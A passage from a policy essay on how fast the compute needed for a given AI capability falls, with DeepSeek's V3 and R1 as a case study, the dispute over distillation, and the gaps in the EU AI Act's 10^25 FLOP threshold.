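The higher estimates also leave out some of the compute. Scher's figures generally cover only pretraining, which was reasonable for most models in his data but not for the few with very large reinforcement learning runs. A bigger omission is the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, where developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training run makes this look like a gain of more than thirty times, even though the teacher had to be trained first.

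Whether to count such gains depends on the purpose. Scher distinguishes "catch-up" progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute requirement falls once someone has reached a capability. Later developers can learn from the first model's outputs, copy published methods, or benefit from knowing that the goal is achievable. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help developers reach a capability that no one has yet. It is harder to measure because we would have to know how much compute the old methods would have needed.

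The catch-up rate applies to a national ceiling if companies abroad keep training larger models, since developers under the ceiling can learn from those models. If every country obeyed the ceiling, nobody would train stronger models for others to learn from. Developers could still distil the models that existed when the ceiling took effect, but to surpass them they would have to rely on frontier progress, which is slower.

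Agreement between some of the estimates also means less than it seems to, because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three figures close to 3: the 2024 result, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4, and a figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* tracked the falling price of getting a given benchmark score from open models, then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Its figure therefore measures the computation needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the computation needed to train one.

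### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Like the formula, all these estimates assume the same rate for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally.

The researchers began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They used a small model of 3.6 million parameters and tested changes such as a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a newer way of representing word order. The largest saving came from moving a normalisation step within each layer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9.

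The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixtures of experts raised the total to about 76-fold, still below the target by a factor of roughly 290.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in larger runs. Before 2017, the leading design for language models was the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, introduced that year, can use all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the reducible loss, the part above the unavoidable error. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster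 as compute increased.

The effect on efficiency follows from setting the two power laws equal. Let G be the factor by which the LSTM needs more compute than a transformer run of size C to reach the same loss. Then

G is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in a transformer's training compute multiplies its compute saving over an LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 7.9 times as much compute. When the same design was trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the factor was 29.

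A second gain of this kind came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small training runs but increasingly more as runs grew.

These results, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, give a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every size for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the transformer supplied 72% of the total and the two scale-dependent changes together supplied 88%. The overall rate is 2.1 times a year, somewhat below the 2024 estimate.

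The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the result assumes that the same power laws hold for runs ten thousand times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. He points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that appear only in larger runs. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with size is fairly solid within the tested range, but the exact share of past progress it explains is uncertain.

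### What small runs gain

If most gains appear only in large runs, small runs catch up more slowly than the headline rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues find that, at 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements from about a decade might amount to a factor of only 20, or roughly 1.3 a year; hardware improved faster.

Forethought, a research organisation, made a similar calculation in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using an earlier version of the same results. From 2017 to 2025, with training runs growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so efficiency at a fixed size would rise much more slowly without another invention of that importance.

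Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would last longer than a threefold yearly gain suggests. A hypothetical example shows why. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes runs of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but runs of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times. Suppose such a method appears every year, the gains multiply, and each gain varies smoothly with run size between those two points. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 2.9 × 10^24 after the first year, a fall by a factor of 3.5. Each later method would apply to a smaller run and save less, and the fourth would cut the requirement by a factor of only 2.5. After four years the requirement would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With a constant factor of four, it would be 3.9 × 10^22, less than a third of that.

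This slowing has the most effect late in the decline, when the compute needed for a capability becomes low enough for small groups to obtain. It does much less to keep a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP meaningful, because runs just below such a ceiling are still large enough to benefit from most known methods.

Some improvements favour small runs. Forethought cites a study that found filtering training data helps at small scale but loses its value as compute grows. Distillation also lets a small run benefit from a large one that somebody else paid for. Scher's data include both kinds of gain, which may be one reason his rates are so high.

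### How measurement changes the rate

The rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, with no new methods introduced along the way. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with size. But the yearly gain is zero when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since each model has the same twofold advantage over it. A rate measured against a very old method can therefore reflect the growth of training runs rather than progress in methods.

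Davidson argues that this problem is smaller in the figures AI companies probably use. The error is large when researchers discover a method, scale up training a thousandfold, and only then measure what the method saves. Davidson thinks companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, which leaves little time for runs to grow. He is asking whether AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress dramatically with a fixed supply of chips. The same question applies to a ceiling on training runs, which also holds compute fixed.

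In his example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. To find the gain at a fixed amount of compute, the company should instead train a model with the new methods using 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain would be 2.5.

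The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is small compared with the range of published estimates, which supports Davidson's view that scale dependence does not explain away fast progress. But the difference compounds, so it matters for a rule meant to last. Over four years, the first rate would lower a requirement by a factor of about 120 and the second by about 39. Davidson calls on companies to publish both measurements. A regulator setting a ceiling would need the second, for runs about as large as the ceiling allows.

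### The rate to plan for

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports historical estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and points out that this decline also forces governments to monitor smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. Two years later, the same training would take roughly 1,000 chips if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, 100 if it fell by a factor of 10, and three if it fell by a factor of 60.

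The last figure is hard to believe. The rate of 60 depends heavily on one unusual threshold, and it is unlikely to continue down to such small training runs, where the gains shrink. But 60 is still a useful upper figure for a single year, especially just after a company has reached a new capability by using far more compute than later developers will need.

At the other end, a rate of 3 is a poor default for a capability that a company has already demonstrated, because it comes from data that end in 2023 and leave out everything after pretraining. Rates of 2 or 3 are more plausible for small runs, or if no one is training larger models to learn from.

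Progress may also be speeding up. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration up to 2023. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Capability also rises with training compute, so this does not show that efficiency is improving twice as fast. If it were, the yearly factor would be squared, and a g of 3 would become 9.

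For planning a ceiling, the best single assumption is therefore that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with 3 as the slow case and 60 to test what happens if that estimate is far too low. A government that assumes too high a rate will forbid some harmless training runs until it raises the ceiling again, but if it assumes too low a rate, someone may legally train a dangerous model. Barnett notes that other states could hardly verify that every copy of such a model had been deleted. If the true rate was 10, a ceiling lowered by a factor of 3 a year would be about 11 times too high after two years.

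## DeepSeek's models and the spread of published methods

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight language model, which means that anyone could download its parameters. V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its training run used too little compute to reach either the European or the American threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with a detailed account of how to train one. Newer models have since overtaken both, but few training runs of that size are as well documented.

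### The training run behind V3

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The 6ND rule gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

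The chip time supports this figure. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large cluster.

DeepSeek put the cost of all stages of its final training run at $5.6 million, assuming that an H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour. This much-quoted figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

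Larger runs had produced models that were no better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, more than six times as much as V3. V3 nevertheless came close to GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a composite score of 94.1 on four benchmarks and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. V3 also outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, in DeepSeek's own tests. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, so training it took about eleven times as many operations per token as training V3.

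### How V3 saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That comparison overstates the gain, because a model that used all its parameters would probably have performed better.

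A mixture-of-experts model wastes capacity if it sends most tokens to the same few experts. Earlier designs added a penalty during training to prevent this, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects how often the model chooses it, lowering the bias when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one upcoming token at a time, so the model could learn more from the same text.

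Other methods made the operations cheaper:

- 8-bit arithmetic replaces 16-bit numbers with shorter ones in many calculations, so a chip can do more operations per second and needs less memory.
- DualPipe, a scheduling method, lets chips exchange data while they compute, so they spend less time waiting.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which saves memory when it generates text.

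These methods reduce the chip time or memory a developer needs but leave the number of operations about the same, so a threshold measured in FLOP does not reflect these savings.

Few of these ideas were entirely new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from the same year, had argued that such progress would undermine thresholds. Compute costs money, so companies try to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Small companies have the most to gain from using less compute, as do Chinese companies, which American export controls left short of chips. The methods then spread through papers and staff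 who change employers.

### R1's recipe and its small copies

OpenAI had released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in 2024 without publishing its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple one. DeepSeek started with V3's base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned a reward for a correct result in the required format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

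A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer has an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The group average replaces the second model of similar size that an older method, PPO, needs to estimate how well an answer should do.

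With this training alone, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training this version, R1-Zero, took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the time spent on V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated the share at a fifth, measured in operations. Judging by DeepSeek's chip-hours, that estimate seems too high, especially since chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text.

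R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran more rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. All the work from V3's base model to R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000.

DeepSeek then used R1's reasoning to teach smaller models. It had collected about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems for which it kept only correct solutions. Creating the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, about $10,000. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba and Meta on them, with sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, going through the examples two or three times. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so three passes come to about 1.3 × 10^10 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model this required

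6 × (32 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. The figure excludes the compute that had already gone into the smaller model and into R1.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that the distilled versions of R1 with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics. For developers limited to small models, distillation, which trains the model on R1's answers, also worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly.

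### Who gains from greater efficiency

The largest developers can keep their lead even as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can also improve their models.

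Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. At first, none can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has moved on to capabilities the others cannot yet reach. The largest developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability.

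The formula for a falling compute requirement gives the length of the delay. Suppose that two developers have the same methods and fixed amounts of compute, and that the larger one has k times as much. The smaller one then reaches each capability

log k / log g

years later. With ten times less compute, it is one year behind if g is 10 and about two years behind if g is 3.

Real developers differ in ways that can change this delay. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and now publish fewer of their methods, both of which lengthen their lead. The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits. It can disappear if a company releases a model's parameters or someone steals them, because others then don't need a large training run.

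Some dangers may also come from small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3, yet similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangers to appear first in general-purpose models, and for these they recommend close oversight of the largest developers. Governments could then use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences. Where attack is much easier than defence, they may have to restrict the spread itself.

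### Open-weight models after R1

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
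| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The three open models show the access effect. All took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the updated R1 equalled it with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, nearly matched GPT-5 within six months with about an eleventh of the compute. An elevenfold reduction would take over a year if the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, so other factors may explain part of the difference. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, GPT-5 may have used more compute than it needed, and Moonshot may have trained its model on the outputs of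 stronger models.

The leading closed models have still stayed ahead, as the performance effect predicts, though compute is not the only reason. If the estimates are roughly right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored no higher.

Estimates of the lead depend on the tests used. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. A commenter on the same post notes that in November 2025 METR rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then almost nine months old. For cyber capabilities, where the lag directly affects safety, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.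 Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate for planning defences.

These lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, so they can make the frontier look closer than it is. In a June 2026 comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months. By then, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

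Open-weight models have also become much larger. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. If Kimi K3 has V3's ratio of active to total parameters and Moonshot trained it on as much text, the run took about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold. The true figure could be well above or below that, since newer models often activate a smaller share of their parameters but train on more text.

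DeepSeek followed V3 and R1 with a preview of V4 in April 2026, V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, fewer than V3 and about a fifth as many as Kimi K3. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash beats Kimi K3 on several coding and cybersecurity benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some tests. But DeepSeek has also raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. That money could pay for much larger training runs.

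### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials attribute much of this catching up to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on its models' outputs (Xu 2026, *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*). American officials made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 in July, and several researchers replied that there was no evidence for it (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

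In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

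The advisory is weak evidence about the original V3 and R1. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train them, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after both releases, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company writes that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That statement does not cover later training stages.

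Ten billion tokens of distillation data would be far too little to replace pretraining, since DeepSeek pretrained V3 on more than a thousand times as much text. But DeepSeek used only 4.3 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to its small models. A few billion well-chosen tokens can therefore make a large difference to a model that already has a strong base.

Two commentators doubt that the Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from the best models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but argues that losing them would not slow the laboratories much. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that using the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning would cost too much and help too little. R1-Zero supports their view, since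 it learned to reason from checkable problems without a teacher's solutions. Distillation probably helps open models catch up faster, but cutting it off would be unlikely to stop them.

Methods and outputs also spread in more than one direction. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Smaller developers then built on that work. More recently, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

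*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement in October 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. Neither step would withdraw the methods DeepSeek has already published.

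## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, normally applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of that amount. Companies may still train and sell models above the threshold, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

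### How the presumption works

The strict rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that test directly would require agreed measurements of capability, so the Act provides a shortcut. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

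The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, must then test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of open-weight models also lose exemptions from some documentation rules.

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. Providers allocate chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking the model's compute throughout its development.

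The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using evidence such as benchmark results or, before training is finished, forecasts from scaling laws. The strict rules apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission reasons that a highly capable model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage.

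The level of capability that the Commission counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer qualify in 2026, even though it can do everything it could before.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also set a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training took.

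### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

The criteria are in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. As enacted in 2024, the list also includes types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The European Commission writes in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

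A model that crosses the threshold falls under the strict rules immediately, which can happen during training, but a designated model falls under them only when the Commission informs its provider. By then, people may have been using the model for months, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall the copies. A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

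### What counts as training compute

The general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply it as follows.

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer builds into this one | Yes |
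| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

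The Act counts operations from the later stages of training toward the threshold, which Heim and Koessler had recommended against. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds very little to the total. The count therefore reflects very little of these stages' effect on capability.

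The exclusion of teacher models is a larger gap. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens of R1's output to train its small models. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so the data required

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

plus whatever went into answers that DeepSeek threw away. Under the guidelines, a developer in the same position would count this amount, but not the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining behind the teacher, which is about ten thousand times larger. If someone had published the data, the developer would count neither.

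A company might try to exploit this by training a very large model for internal use and releasing only a distilled copy. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so it could argue that the copy is a version of the larger model. That argument would not work against a different company that trains its own model on the larger model's outputs.

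A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself, with its own duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently exceed the limit.

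R1 shows how high that limit is. Turning V3's base model into R1 took about 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining V3. If another company had done this work, it would have produced one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025 while staying far below the limit.

### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

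The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, and the historical trend in training suggested 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the first estimate three times as much weight as the second, for a weighted average of 4.1-fold a year.

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 to divide the compute for training released models among different model sizes. In 2023, about 90% of this compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 8.6% into the next factor of ten down. Earlier years had a similar pattern, with each size class receiving roughly ten times as much compute as the class below. Since each model in the larger class also takes about ten times as much compute to train, each class contains about the same number of models. The forecast also depends on the size of the largest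 run, which Kumar and Manning allowed to vary from 5% to 50% of all training compute in a year.

This pattern explains why the count accelerates. The forecast puts about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. At that rate per tenfold range, about 30 new models a year cross the European threshold when the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, because two tenfold ranges lie above it. At 10^28 FLOP, there are three ranges and about 45 new models a year. The yearly number keeps rising as long as the largest runs keep growing and the threshold stays fixed.

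The number of models that fall under the Act could be lower than forecast, because some Chinese models may never reach the European market and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because the database omits many less prominent models and the forecast ignores modified versions.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If the unit stayed that size and every model in the median forecast fell under the Act, it would have between four and five models per staff member by the end of 2028.

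In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation for V3, the same run would cost about $17 million, which many more companies can afford now than could in 2024.

### Capable models below the threshold

While more models cross the threshold, the capability it once indicated requires less compute. Suppose a capability needed exactly 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it was about 1.1 × 10^24 when enforcement began two years later. If it fell tenfold a year, it was 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The second figure is probably too low, because efficiency gains shrink in smaller runs, but even the first is well below the threshold.

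Part of this drop is irrelevant under the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models and so does not aim to cover a model that merely matches the best of 2024. This definition is a sensible way to focus a small staff on new risks, but it is poorly suited to capabilities that remain dangerous after better models appear, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon.

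But some models near the frontier have also stayed below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is one of them, and Grok 4, released six months earlier, took about 86 times as much compute to train. Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be 50 times too high for that model to fall below the threshold.

### Compute spent when a model is used

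All of these figures are for training compute. A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute to answer each question, known as inference compute. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or try many times and keep the best answer. This does not change the model's parameters, so it does not add to its training compute.

Repeated attempts show how large the effect can be. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

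1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. For a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so 500 attempts take 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train V3.

The calculation is optimistic for many tasks, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way and few real problems come with a program that checks the answer. The calculation best fits mathematics, programming and some kinds of hacking, where the attacker can see whether the attack worked.

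*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none imposes duties based on inference compute. As an illustration, it suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. Developers can also make a modest model more capable without further training by connecting it to tools and a persistent memory.

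The same operation can therefore count toward the threshold or not, depending on when it takes place. If a developer has a model write a thousand answers and trains on the best of them, the compute for all thousand counts, but none of it counts if a user has the finished model write the answers and picks the best.

Adding inference compute to the total would not fix this. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes about 2, so a model uses as much compute in service as it did in training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular chatbot trained on as much text as V3 would reach that point after about 44 billion simple answers of a thousand tokens each, but the total would not show how hard a task it can do. Capability depends instead on how much compute someone spends on a single task, which a regulator cannot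 know before the model's release and which even the developer never learns if the weights are open.

Providers must test models above the threshold, and good tests would give the models tools and plenty of time. For models below the threshold, the main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate them on grounds such as autonomy and tool use.

### Whether compute is still a good first filter

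The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also do not account for capability that comes from how people use a model.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper misjudges what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. In their view, a threshold is meant to show regulators which models may pose large-scale risks and to make companies invest in understanding those risks. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on evaluations. Compute suits the first step because it is known before training, it is cheap to measure, and outsiders can check it, for instance through cloud companies' records.

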